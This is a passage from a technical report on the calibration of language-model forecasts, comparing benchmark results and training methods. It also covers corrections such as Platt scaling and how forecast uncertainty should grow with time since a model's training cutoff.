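| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

All five models were more confident than accurate, although the prompt told them to be calibrated. The standard error of each accuracy figure is almost 3 points, so the gap between Claude's confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. The other four gaps are too large to be due to chance unless many of the questions were closely related.

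Claude Opus 4.5 gave the probability of "yes" as instructed. Combining Nel's ten bins into five makes its curve less noisy.

| Range | Average forecast | Events that happened | Number of forecasts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20% | 10% | 19% | 68 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 34% | 73 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 34% | 70 |
| 60–80% | 69% | 64% | 53 |
| 80–100% | 91% | 69% | 36 |

The curve is too flat at both ends, which indicates overconfidence. The clearest error is at the top end, where the 95% interval for the observed frequency runs from about 53% to 82%. Claude's forecasts averaged 44%, while 40% of the events happened, a slight lean towards yes.

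Claude's calibration looks similar on the 3,000 Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, though the paper has no reliability curve or ECE. Claude Opus has a miscalibration term of 0.012 on later markets, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and frequency. This figure does not show whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious. The same term for Opus 4.5 on the Kalshi questions works out to 0.020, but chance alone would contribute about 0.006 in a test that small.

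Newer versions were no better on those markets. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's, a small but statistically significant difference. The Claude models also tended to make their largest errors on the same questions. The correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.75 on the later markets, so combining several models would remove only part of the error.

Some tests find a different kind of miscalibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes leading models as underconfident about scientific hypotheses, half of which turned out to have support. "Underconfident" here seems to mean that the models' average probabilities were below 50%, so they leaned towards no. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% helped somewhat, so part of the miscalibration was probably a wrong guess about the base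 rate. An evaluator could mistake this for a general fault in how the models judge evidence.

### Reasoning

Nel concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration. The corrected comparison still partly fits this conclusion. The three models he lists as using extended reasoning or enhanced for it have gaps of 12 to 16 points, compared with 4.5 and 9.4 for the other two. But these models come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning.

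*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has a cleaner comparison because it tested the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a metric that appears to be ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.139 for a Qwen model and from 0.155 to 0.193 for a Llama model. Their Brier scores also worsened, to 0.264 and 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

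However, these were token probabilities, which reasoning may affect more than it affects stated numbers. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, token-based calibration depends on whether a model can determine its probabilities for the possible answers before it starts to write. A model that works out its answer while reasoning does not meet this condition.

Qwen3 did better with reasoning than without it on the scientific hypotheses, where models stated their probabilities. Given this result and the mixed results of earlier prompt experiments, there is little reason to expect reasoning to harm stated forecasts in general.

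### Question type

Wu and colleagues tested six tuned models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. In the multiple-choice version, a model had to pick the method that would achieve a certain result. In the yes-or-no version, it had to judge whether a specific finding would appear by a given date. The models also stated their confidence in each answer. The table shows four of the six models.

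| Model | Multiple choice: confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Yes or no: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 82% | 0.03 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 72% | 0.01 | 71% | 51% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 59% | 0.32 | 56% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 82% | 43% | 0.39 | 76% | 45% | 0.31 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very well calibrated on multiple choice, so tuning does not have to ruin calibration. Their calibration did not come from memory alone. In a subset of 500 advances that the researchers split by each model's own cutoff, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.040 before the cutoff and 0.041 after it, and Claude's was 0.074 before and 0.040 after. DeepSeek R1's rose from 0.252 to 0.332. But in the multiple-choice questions it is given that something will work, and the model only has to pick what. That depends more on scientific judgement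 than most forecasts do.

The yes-or-no results look much worse, partly because of how the researchers made the questions. They turned published findings into questions that resolve yes, then altered a detail of each finding to make questions that count as "no". As a result, about 43% of the answers are yes, far more than if someone had listed equally specific findings in advance. For example, GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a question about a particular effect of opioid drugs in mice because such a specific result seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. This reasoning was sensible, even though the finding did appear.

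Some of the "no" answers are also doubtful. One altered question added a size limit to a published result about metal catalysts. It counts as "no" because the paper's abstract doesn't mention particles that small, but someone may still have shown the result for them. The models were clearly overconfident on this set of questions, but the size of the error is weak evidence of how they would do on questions that people ask before the event.

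Differences between subjects are harder to measure, because most tests have few questions on each. On the 34 Polymarket questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and Opus 4.6 had 0.229. That is a small sample, and a Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, so the difference doesn't establish that the newer model is badly calibrated on geopolitics.

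### Retrieval

Wu and colleagues also let some models search the web for information from before their cutoffs, and they report the effect on calibration for three of them. On later events, search lowered GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.152 to 0.060 on the original yes-or-no questions, but raised it from 0.211 to 0.461 on the altered questions, where the answer is always no. The lower ECE is weak evidence of better calibration, because the original questions all resolve yes and a model can get a low ECE on them just by saying "yes" with high confidence.

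Giving the two kinds of question equal weight shows what happened overall. Overconfidence here means average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without search | With search | Overconfidence without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 49% | 14 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 49% | 9 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 58% | 16 | 21 |

Search made all three models more overconfident without making them noticeably more accurate. Related papers may have made both the real and the altered finding seem more plausible. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for most models when they added retrieval to questions about current events. Retrieved text probably helps calibration when it contains evidence that favors one outcome over the others, and harms it when it only adds detail.

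*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) gives examples of how news can mislead a model. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly forecast "yes". When given search results mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it changed its answer to "no". In another case, headlines about a likely tariff increase changed a confident and correct "no" to a "yes".

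Their averages are much less informative than these cases. They asked four tuned models 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 in each of six subjects, with and without up to ten news excerpts. They report that news helped on finance and sport and hurt on entertainment and technology. But with only 25 questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.15 to 0.20 by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.19 without news and 0.20 with it, so this test can't show that GPT-5 was miscalibrated or that news changed its calibration.

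The results for GPT-4.1 also seem to mix its confidence in an answer with the probability of "yes". On geopolitics, it had an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given "yes" a probability of at least 0.5 whenever it answered "yes" and at most 0.5 whenever it answered "no", the squared error would have been at most 0.25 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34. Examples in the paper show both readings of the prompt. One "no" has a confidence of 0.34, which fits the probability of "yes", and another has 0.85, which fits confidence in the answer.

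### The missing comparison

A brief search found no reliability curves for a base model and its tuned version on the same questions about events after the cutoff. The closest work is by Yuan and colleagues, who tested two versions of OLMo, an open model, with and without tuning, apparently using only Metaculus questions from after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | "Brier score", base | "Brier score", tuned |
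|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 7B | 188 | 21% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 145 | 51% | 59% | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The tuned versions look better on both of these measures, whereas tuning harmed calibration on the exam questions. But the "Brier score" here compares a model's confidence with a figure based on the crowd's last forecast, not with the outcome. If the crowd gave the actual outcome a probability $P$, the target is

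$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\log_2 P)}}$$

The target can't exceed 0.73, even if the crowd was certain and right, so a model that was also certain and right would still lose points. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. An average of 0.82 would be possible only if the crowd had given the actual outcome a probability below 25% on at least three fifths of the questions, which is very unlikely just before the questions resolved. The base OLMo 7B's accuracy of 21% on yes-or-no questions suggests that it leaned strongly towards one answer. This is evidence against assuming that base models make calibrated forecasts, but it does not measure their calibration.

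A better experiment would use open models whose developers publish the base version and a copy after each stage of tuning. Every copy would answer the same questions, all of which opened after the last copy was released. The evaluator would record the probability each copy assigns to "yes" as the next token and, separately, the probability it states for the event. Each prompt would include the same few solved examples, since a base model might not otherwise recognize the task. The evaluator would also ask about the opposite of each event to detect any bias towards "yes".

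The evaluator should test the tuned copies both with and without the chat format, starting with reasoning and retrieval off. The evaluator could then add reasoning and retrieval one at a time, giving every copy the same saved articles.

About 1,600 independent questions would be enough to detect effects as large as those on MMLU. With that many questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.025 from sampling error alone, while tuning and the chat format together raised the average ECE on MMLU by 0.16. Resampling the same groups of questions for every copy would give an error bar for the difference between copies, which matters more here than the error bar for each copy.

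If tuning makes the token probabilities overconfident but the tuned model's stated numbers are well calibrated, users lose little by asking the tuned model for a number. If the base model's token probabilities are well calibrated and the tuned model is overconfident in both its token probabilities and its stated numbers, forecasters have a good reason to return to base models. If the base model is badly calibrated, as the base models were on incomes, the common claim about base models would not extend from exam questions to forecasts.

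## Training and correcting forecasts with resolved outcomes

Developers can use resolved questions to improve a model's calibration as well as to measure it. They can train the model on the outcomes, or leave the model unchanged and fit a formula that adjusts its forecasts. In both cases, the final test needs questions that were not used for training or fitting.

### What the reward teaches

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty, as the earlier example of a 60% event showed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. Using the negative Brier score as the reward removes this incentive. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the event's true chance. The model is trained on outcomes rather than true chances, but over thousands of questions the luck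 in single outcomes mostly averages out.

The training algorithm can push forecasts away from calibration even when the reward favors calibrated ones. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It also divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so that every question has a similar influence. Suppose a model forecasts 70% for an event whose true probability is 70%. Under the Brier score, raising the forecast by one point would gain about 0.006 if the event happens and lose about 0.014 if it doesn't. These balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014. After the division, the gain and the loss count equally. Since the gain comes 70% of the time, training pushes the forecast up.

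In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this effect. It implies that the training target in the example starts at about 84% instead of 70% and keeps rising as the forecasts rise. They also trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With it, accuracy hardly changed, but the Brier and log scores got steadily worse, mostly because calibration worsened. The division made forecasts too extreme in these runs, though in theory it could also make them too cautious when a question has several possible answers.

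### A model trained on Polymarket outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. For each of 10,000 Polymarket questions, they chose a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

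With ordinary GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. In one case, it called the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The researchers penalized such answers and added another 100,000 automatically generated questions. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions.

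| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size, so training removed a large part of the miscalibration beyond that level. The difference between the two trained models is within the margin of error. Both were much less accurate than the market.

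The training headlines may have contained leaks. Turtel and colleagues used another model to remove questions whose headlines revealed later information, but they describe doing this only for the test set. The headlines came from Exa, whose date filter performed badly in Tao and colleagues' tests. If training headlines often revealed the outcome, the reward would have taught the model to rely too heavily on headlines, and it would tend to be overconfident when the headlines contained no leaks.

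### Different rewards, different calibration

Every strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts, but with limited training, different scores can give different results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five such scores. The untrained model's ECE was 0.110. It fell to 0.043 with the log score and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a score that gives most weight to errors near 50%. Such a score barely distinguishes a forecast of 90% from one of 99%, which would explain the smaller improvement. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the gap between the log and Brier results could easily be chance.

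In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 short-answer questions written from news articles, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For each short-answer question, the model gives an answer and the probability $q$ that it is right. If the true probability is $c$, the expected reward under their version of the Brier score is $2cq-q^2$, which reaches its maximum of $c^2$ when $q=c$.

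A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth only 0.0025, barely more than the 0 for stating zero confidence. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a right answer raises the value of the same guess to 0.0525, and the best $q$ is still $c$. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy improved, with no loss on the Brier measure. Rewarding right answers alone made the stated probabilities so poor that the model would have scored better by always giving zero confidence. Rewarding accuracy is therefore compatible with calibration as long as the reward also includes a proper score for the stated probability.

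The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B on 302 news questions from May to August 2025, after the release of Qwen3's weights. Training also improved its calibration on three tests of existing knowledge rather than forecasting. But after training, the probabilities it gave to an event happening and not happening were further from adding up to 100%.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. On 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, OpenForecaster-8B had an ECE of 0.084, compared with 0.164 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement was smaller on 3,208 Kalshi questions, from 0.116 to 0.093. Future-as-a-label-32B, another model trained on outcomes, had a much lower ECE than its starting model on the first set (0.046 against 0.111) but a higher one on Kalshi (0.159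 against 0.097). Calibration learned from one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another.

Training recipes don't always work on other models. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved on one benchmark and worsened on another. Their own method, which scores forecasts made on several dates before each event, improved the score on both. To find out why, they had the trained and untrained models forecast from the same saved articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors for all possible answers. Articles found by the trained model improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and a little came from better searching.

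### Platt scaling

Correcting the finished forecasts is much cheaper, and it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. The standard method, Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds of each forecast:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

The evaluator chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the best log score on a set of resolved questions. The correction moves forecasts towards 50% if $a$ is below 1 and away from 50% if $a$ is above 1. A negative $b$ lowers every forecast.

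The model in the earlier reliability example gave 90% to events that happened 75% of the time and 60% to events that happened 55% of the time. Its odds of 9 to 1 should therefore have been 3 to 1. Halving the log-odds ($a=0.5$, $b=0$) makes this correction, because 3 is the square root of 9. It also turns 60% into 55%, which matches the other group. It would turn 99% into 91%, but the example has no forecasts that high to test this.

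Platt scaling with a positive $a$ never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can't improve discrimination. When forecasts contain little information, it moves them all close to the base rate. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found this when correcting the confidence of models that classify text. Calibration error often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the corrected probabilities were nearly all alike. This loss of sharpness may be appropriate if the original confidence was only weakly related to whether the model was right.

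The right correction also depends on the system. *AIA Forecaster* uses Platt scaling as its last step, and its combined forecasts improved when moved further from 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) also moved forecasts further from 50%, using a fixed $a$ of $\sqrt3$ taken from earlier work, which turns 70% into 81%. Its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. An evaluator should therefore fit the correction to the system in use. A simple correction may be enough. In *CHAIN* (2026), temperature scaling, which adjusts only $a$, did best of six standard corrections on average across 24 combinations of models and datasets.

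### Corrections that depend on the question

A single correction fitted to all questions can miss errors that cancel across topics. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 election questions and 100 economic questions, and 85 of the election questions and 55 of the economic questions resolve yes. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so the reliability curve looks perfect and Platt scaling changes nothing, even though the forecasts are 15 points too low on elections and 15 points too high on the economy.

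In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy addresses this with a hierarchical version of Platt scaling. It adds a separate offset $\delta_s$ for each source of questions:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b+\delta_s$$

A penalty on large offsets keeps a source with few questions from getting an extreme correction. In the example, offsets of about +0.9 for elections and −0.6 for the economy would fix both errors. The formula can't correct a model that is overconfident on one source and underconfident on another, because that would require a separate $a$ for each source.

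The gains were modest. Murphy reports them on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where moving from 70 to 71 means lowering the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084. For Kimi K2.5 with market prices in the prompt, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the hierarchical version added 0.98. Without the prices, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no statistically clear gain. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Murphy fitted each correction on all the other forecasts, which could include forecasts for the same question at a different horizon.

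The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator from Dai and colleagues goes further by using the question as well as another model's forecast. It is a small language model that returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's average is the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is. The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, chose its settings using questions from April to July, and tested it on later ones. The table shows its results when correcting Qwen3-8B's forecasts.

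| Forecast | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated by Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

(Isotonic regression replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin, after merging bins as Dimitriadis and colleagues do. The Platt scaling here multiplies the probability itself by $a$, not its log-odds, so it may understate what the usual version can do.)

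Much of the improvement on the first set probably comes from learning that most answers are no. Only 17% of those questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 17% would score 0.141, as good as isotonic regression and almost as good as the calibrator. With Claude Sonnet 4's more informative forecasts, the calibrator reached a score of 0.125 and an ECE of 0.027. Platt scaling came close, with a score of 0.129 and an ECE of 0.034.

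The calibrator also beat OpenForecaster-8B on both sets of questions, but this doesn't settle whether correction is better than training, because the two systems were trained on different data. Only the calibrator was trained mainly on questions from the platforms in the first test. Xu and colleagues call for a comparison with the same model, data and computing budget.

### Learning from human forecasts

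The calibrator learns from both the outcome of a question and the spread of human forecasts on it. A human forecast contains more information than a single yes or no, and adding the human forecasts improved discrimination for all four models in the main results. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 but rose slightly for the two Qwen3 models.

A model that matches human forecasts also copies their errors. Dai and colleagues tested this by distorting the human forecasts used in training. When they moved every forecast halfway to 50%, the ECE of Claude's corrected forecasts rose from 0.036 to 0.174, even though the calibrator also learned from the true outcomes. Raising every human forecast by 10 points increased ECE to 0.109. Lowering them all by 10 points did not worsen calibration, presumably because few test questions resolved yes. Human forecasts are a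 useful training target where people are well calibrated, which can only be checked against outcomes.

### When the correction no longer fits

On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made Qwen3-8B's calibration worse. A higher base rate is a likely reason. The paper doesn't give Kalshi's base rate, but 40% of Nel's Kalshi questions resolved yes. If a correction is fitted on questions with a 17% base rate and applied to questions with a 40% base rate, the correct odds are about 3.3 times higher than the correction gives, assuming the forecasts are equally informative in both sets. An event that the correction puts at 24% would have a chance of about 50%.

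The same thing can happen between two periods on one platform. An evaluator who knows that only the base rate has changed can correct the forecasts in the example by adding $\ln 3.3\approx1.2$ to $b$. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that a change in the kind of question needs a different remedy, and that you can't tell which change occurred from the failure of one remedy. It is safer to refit the correction regularly on recent questions and to check calibration separately for each major topic.

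### Leakage during training

A model trained on outcomes up to April has learned some of April's news, so a question with a forecast date in February is no longer a fair test, even if that question wasn't in the training set. Training repeatedly on the same questions also lets the model earn reward by memorizing outcomes. Turtel and colleagues found that this repetition led to severe overfitting, so they used each question once, in chronological order. Chandak and colleagues trained on their questions five times and noticed no difference between chronological and random order, yet their model still improved on later events. The order of the training questions may matter less than testing on a later period.

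Training on resolved outcomes also does harm when those outcomes were already in the model's earlier training data. If the model can recall that an event happened, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward, so it learns to be certain. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on forecasts dated after the release of GLM-4.5-Air. Much of OpenForesight is older than Qwen3's release, so Qwen3's earlier training data may have included some of the answers.

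Fitting a correction to outcomes the model remembers is just as risky. Partial memory makes the model look underconfident, so Platt scaling would give an $a$ above 1. With $a=1.4$, the correction would raise a well-calibrated 90% forecast of a new event to 96%.

The question text can also leak the answer, as it originally did in more than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight. When Chandak and colleagues trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

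### Three periods in order

The training, fitting and test periods must follow one another without overlap. For a model with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, an evaluator could use these dates:

| Stage | First forecast date | Last resolution date |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 1 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Fit the correction | 1 May 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| Test the corrected forecasts | 1 August 2026 | 31 October 2026 |

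Every test forecast should come after the last training question has resolved, as Turtel and colleagues required. Sorting questions by resolution date alone doesn't ensure this, because a question that resolves in September may have a forecast date in June, before the July outcomes used to fit the correction were known. Within each period, the evaluator should also keep only questions whose deadlines have passed, or early resolutions will bias the fitted correction towards yes.

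Training also makes the model's cutoff harder to define. By 1 August, the model in the table has been trained on outcomes up to three months before that date, but only for the events in its training questions. Its knowledge of everything else still ends seven months before 1 August.

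## How uncertainty should grow with time since the cutoff, and whether it does

A model without access to news has the same information on every day after its cutoff. In the interest-rate example with Llama 3.3, the staleness was 61 days and the horizon 121. A person who had followed the news until the forecast date would have been forecasting 121 days ahead, but the model, without retrieval, was forecasting 182 days ahead, the sum of the two periods.

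Changes after the cutoff add up to greater uncertainty for questions about how things will stand on a certain date, but not always for questions about what will happen between two dates. If a volcano has a constant 5% chance of erupting in any month, the chance of an eruption in June is 5% however old the model's information is. The question itself can also reveal what has happened since the cutoff. If someone asks in March whether a ceasefire will last until June, the model can infer that there is a ceasefire, even if the fighting was continuing at its cutoff.

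Retrieval makes up for a model's outdated knowledge to the extent that it finds the relevant news. Dai and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, articles from an archive that ended on a chosen date. The model's accuracy improved when the archive ended later, and it dropped noticeably just after the archive's last day.

### Three ways a forecast can change

How a forecast should change with time depends on how the thing being forecast changes. Suppose a share price is 100 at the cutoff, and its monthly changes are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The variances of independent changes add, so after $n$ months the standard deviation is $4\sqrt{n}$. If the changes follow a normal distribution, with $\Phi$ as its cumulative function, the chance that the price is above 110 is

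$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{10}{4\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

This probability is 0.6% after one month, 11% after four and 27% after sixteen, and it keeps rising towards 50%. The chance that the price is between 90 and 110 falls from 99% after one month to 47% after sixteen, then continues towards zero.

Other questions are about states that begin and end, such as whether a country has a minority government. Suppose this is true 30% of the time. A minority government has a 7% chance of ending in any month, and a country without one has a 3% chance of getting one. If the forecast is $p_n$ after $n$ months, then

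$$p_{n+1}=0.93\,p_n+0.03\,(1-p_n)=0.03+0.9\,p_n$$

Subtracting 0.3 from both sides gives $p_{n+1}-0.3=0.9\,(p_n-0.3)$, so the gap between the forecast and the base rate shrinks by a tenth every month. For a country that had a minority government at the cutoff,

$$p_n=0.3+0.7\times0.9^n$$

The forecast falls from 93% after one month to 50% after twelve and 36% after twenty-four. For a country that didn't have one, it rises from 3% to 22% and then 28%.

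The third case is an event that can happen only once, such as a long-serving leader leaving office. If the chance is 5% each month, the probability that it has happened within $n$ months is $1-0.95^n$, which is 46% after a year and 95% after five years. Uncertainty peaks after about 14 months, when the probability is near 50%, and then falls. A model that moved all its forecasts towards 50% as time passed would be badly wrong about this event after five years.

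In each case the forecast approaches the base rate for questions of that kind over that length of time, which someone could estimate from general knowledge without any recent news. The base rate may be 50%, 30% or almost 100%. Forecasts lose sharpness as they approach it. A 95% forecast that a leader will have left after five years is therefore not sharp in this sense, because 95% of such leaders will have left by then.

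### Worse scores with perfect calibration

Suppose two forecasters know which countries had minority governments at the cutoff. One follows the formula, and the other keeps giving a 93% chance of a minority government to the countries that had one and 3% to the rest, however much time has passed.

| Months since cutoff | Standard deviation of forecasts (formula) | Brier score (formula) | Miscalibration (unchanged forecasts) | Brier score (unchanged forecasts) |
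|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.193 | 0.080 | 0.273 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.209 | 0.141 | 0.350 |

The first forecaster stays perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score still rises almost to 0.21, the score of a constant 30% forecast. The second does worse than that constant forecast within a year. Because both scores rise, an evaluator can't tell from a rising Brier score alone whether a model's calibration has changed.

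A model could easily resemble the second forecaster if it treats its cutoff as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models what year it was. Before tuning, a small OLMo model gave inconsistent answers, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After tuning, it always answered 2023, the year its training data ended. If a model like this is asked in late 2024 about the next month and isn't told the date, it may forecast as if that month were only one month after its cutoff. Putting the date in the prompt may not fix this, since a model can state the right year while its verb tenses imply another. Nobody seems to have tested which of the two years its forecasts follow.

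### Bounds across horizons

Economists have a related check for forecasters who predict the same thing at several horizons. Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, show that when forecasts are the best possible under squared error, their average squared error can't fall as the horizon grows, and the variance of the forecasts can't rise.

The first limit holds because a forecaster with newer information could always ignore it and repeat an older forecast, so the best forecast from newer information can't be worse on average. The second follows because the errors of a best forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast itself. The variance of the outcome $Y$ is then the sum of two parts:

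$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}(\text{forecast})+\text{average squared error}$$

For the forecaster who follows the formula, the variance of the forecasts plus the error is 0.170 + 0.040 = 0.21 after one month and 0.017 + 0.193 = 0.21 after twelve. If the error grows, the variance has to shrink by the same amount.

An evaluator can check the variance without knowing any outcomes, and so could check forecasts for 2035 today. Patton and Timmermann wanted such a test because governments often revise economic figures, which makes it unclear which version the forecasters were trying to predict. They applied their tests to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth and inflation, and found that these fell short of the best possible forecasts in ways that conventional tests often missed.

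They also point out that a test without outcomes checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Someone with coherent beliefs about an imaginary economy would pass. The limits also allow the variance to stay the same, which is a problem when testing a stale language model. The forecaster who never changes 93% and 3% passes, with a forecast variance of 0.170 at every distance. Its errors do grow, and it passes the test on those too.

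A conventional test that uses outcomes does detect the fault. The evaluator fits a straight line that predicts the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. For the unchanged forecasts, the slope is 0.31 after twelve months and 0.09 after twenty-four, so a ten-point difference between two forecasts corresponds to a difference in how often the events happen of only about three points at twelve months and one point at twenty-four.

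The variance limit also assumes that the outcome is equally variable at every distance. That is false for questions about whether something has happened by now, where the base rate rises from 5% to 95%. Patton and Timmermann show that the limits hold without this assumption if the evaluator compares forecasts of the same event made at different times. For a language model without retrieval, this means comparing versions with different cutoffs. A newer version is usually also a better forecaster, so its forecasts may vary more because of greater skill as well as fresher information.

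### A test by time since the cutoff

To measure the effect of staleness on one model, an evaluator needs questions that differ in date but in little else. Questions from templates suit this best, such as whether each of 100 countries will have a minority government on the first of the month. The evaluator should

1. set any numerical thresholds from data published before the cutoff, because a threshold close to the current value would show the model roughly where things stand,
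2. state the forecast date in every prompt and keep the horizon fixed, for example at 30 days,
3. sort the questions by staleness, for example 1–3, 4–6, 7–12 and 13–24 months, with the same number in each group,
4. plot the slope of the fitted line and the average forecast minus the base rate for each group, and
5. plot the standard deviation of the forecasts on a separate chart.

Equal group sizes matter because evaluators usually have fewer questions about the most recent months, and the small samples alone would make the model look badly calibrated on those months.

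If the forecasts become less spread out and the slope stays near one, the model is allowing for time correctly. If the spread stays the same and the slope falls, the model is forecasting as if the cutoff were the present. If the slope rises well above one, the model has become too cautious.

Questions may get harder from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to the model. Testing a second model, with a cutoff a year later, on the same questions helps separate this effect from that of the model's outdated knowledge. If calibration worsens for both models in the same calendar month, the questions have probably changed. If it worsens the same number of months after each model's cutoff, outdated knowledge is the more likely cause.

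### Whether models become less certain

Dhingra and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, using T5 models they had trained on news from 2010 to 2018. They wrote 86 fill-in queries about cities and countries, in three groups by how often the answer changes. For example, the host city of the basketball All-Star Game changes almost every year, while the Space Needle stays in Seattle. They varied the year in the query and measured the entropy of the model's answers, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is zero when the model is certain and about 5.3 when it gives 200 cities equal probability.

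A T5 model not trained on the news articles had the same low entropy for every year and every kind of query. It gave few correct answers about later years, so it was confidently wrong about them. The models trained on nine years of news became less certain with time, and were least certain about the facts that change most often. The version trained with a year label on each sentence had nearly flat entropy on the stable facts until 2022. After that, its uncertainty wrongly rose even for landmarks.

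In a second test, Dhingra and colleagues took facts that each model had got right for 2018 and asked about the years up to 2029. All the models gave the old answer a lower probability as the year advanced. For the version with year labels, the probability fell faster if the answer had already changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. This is the right behaviour, because some facts stay true for longer than others.

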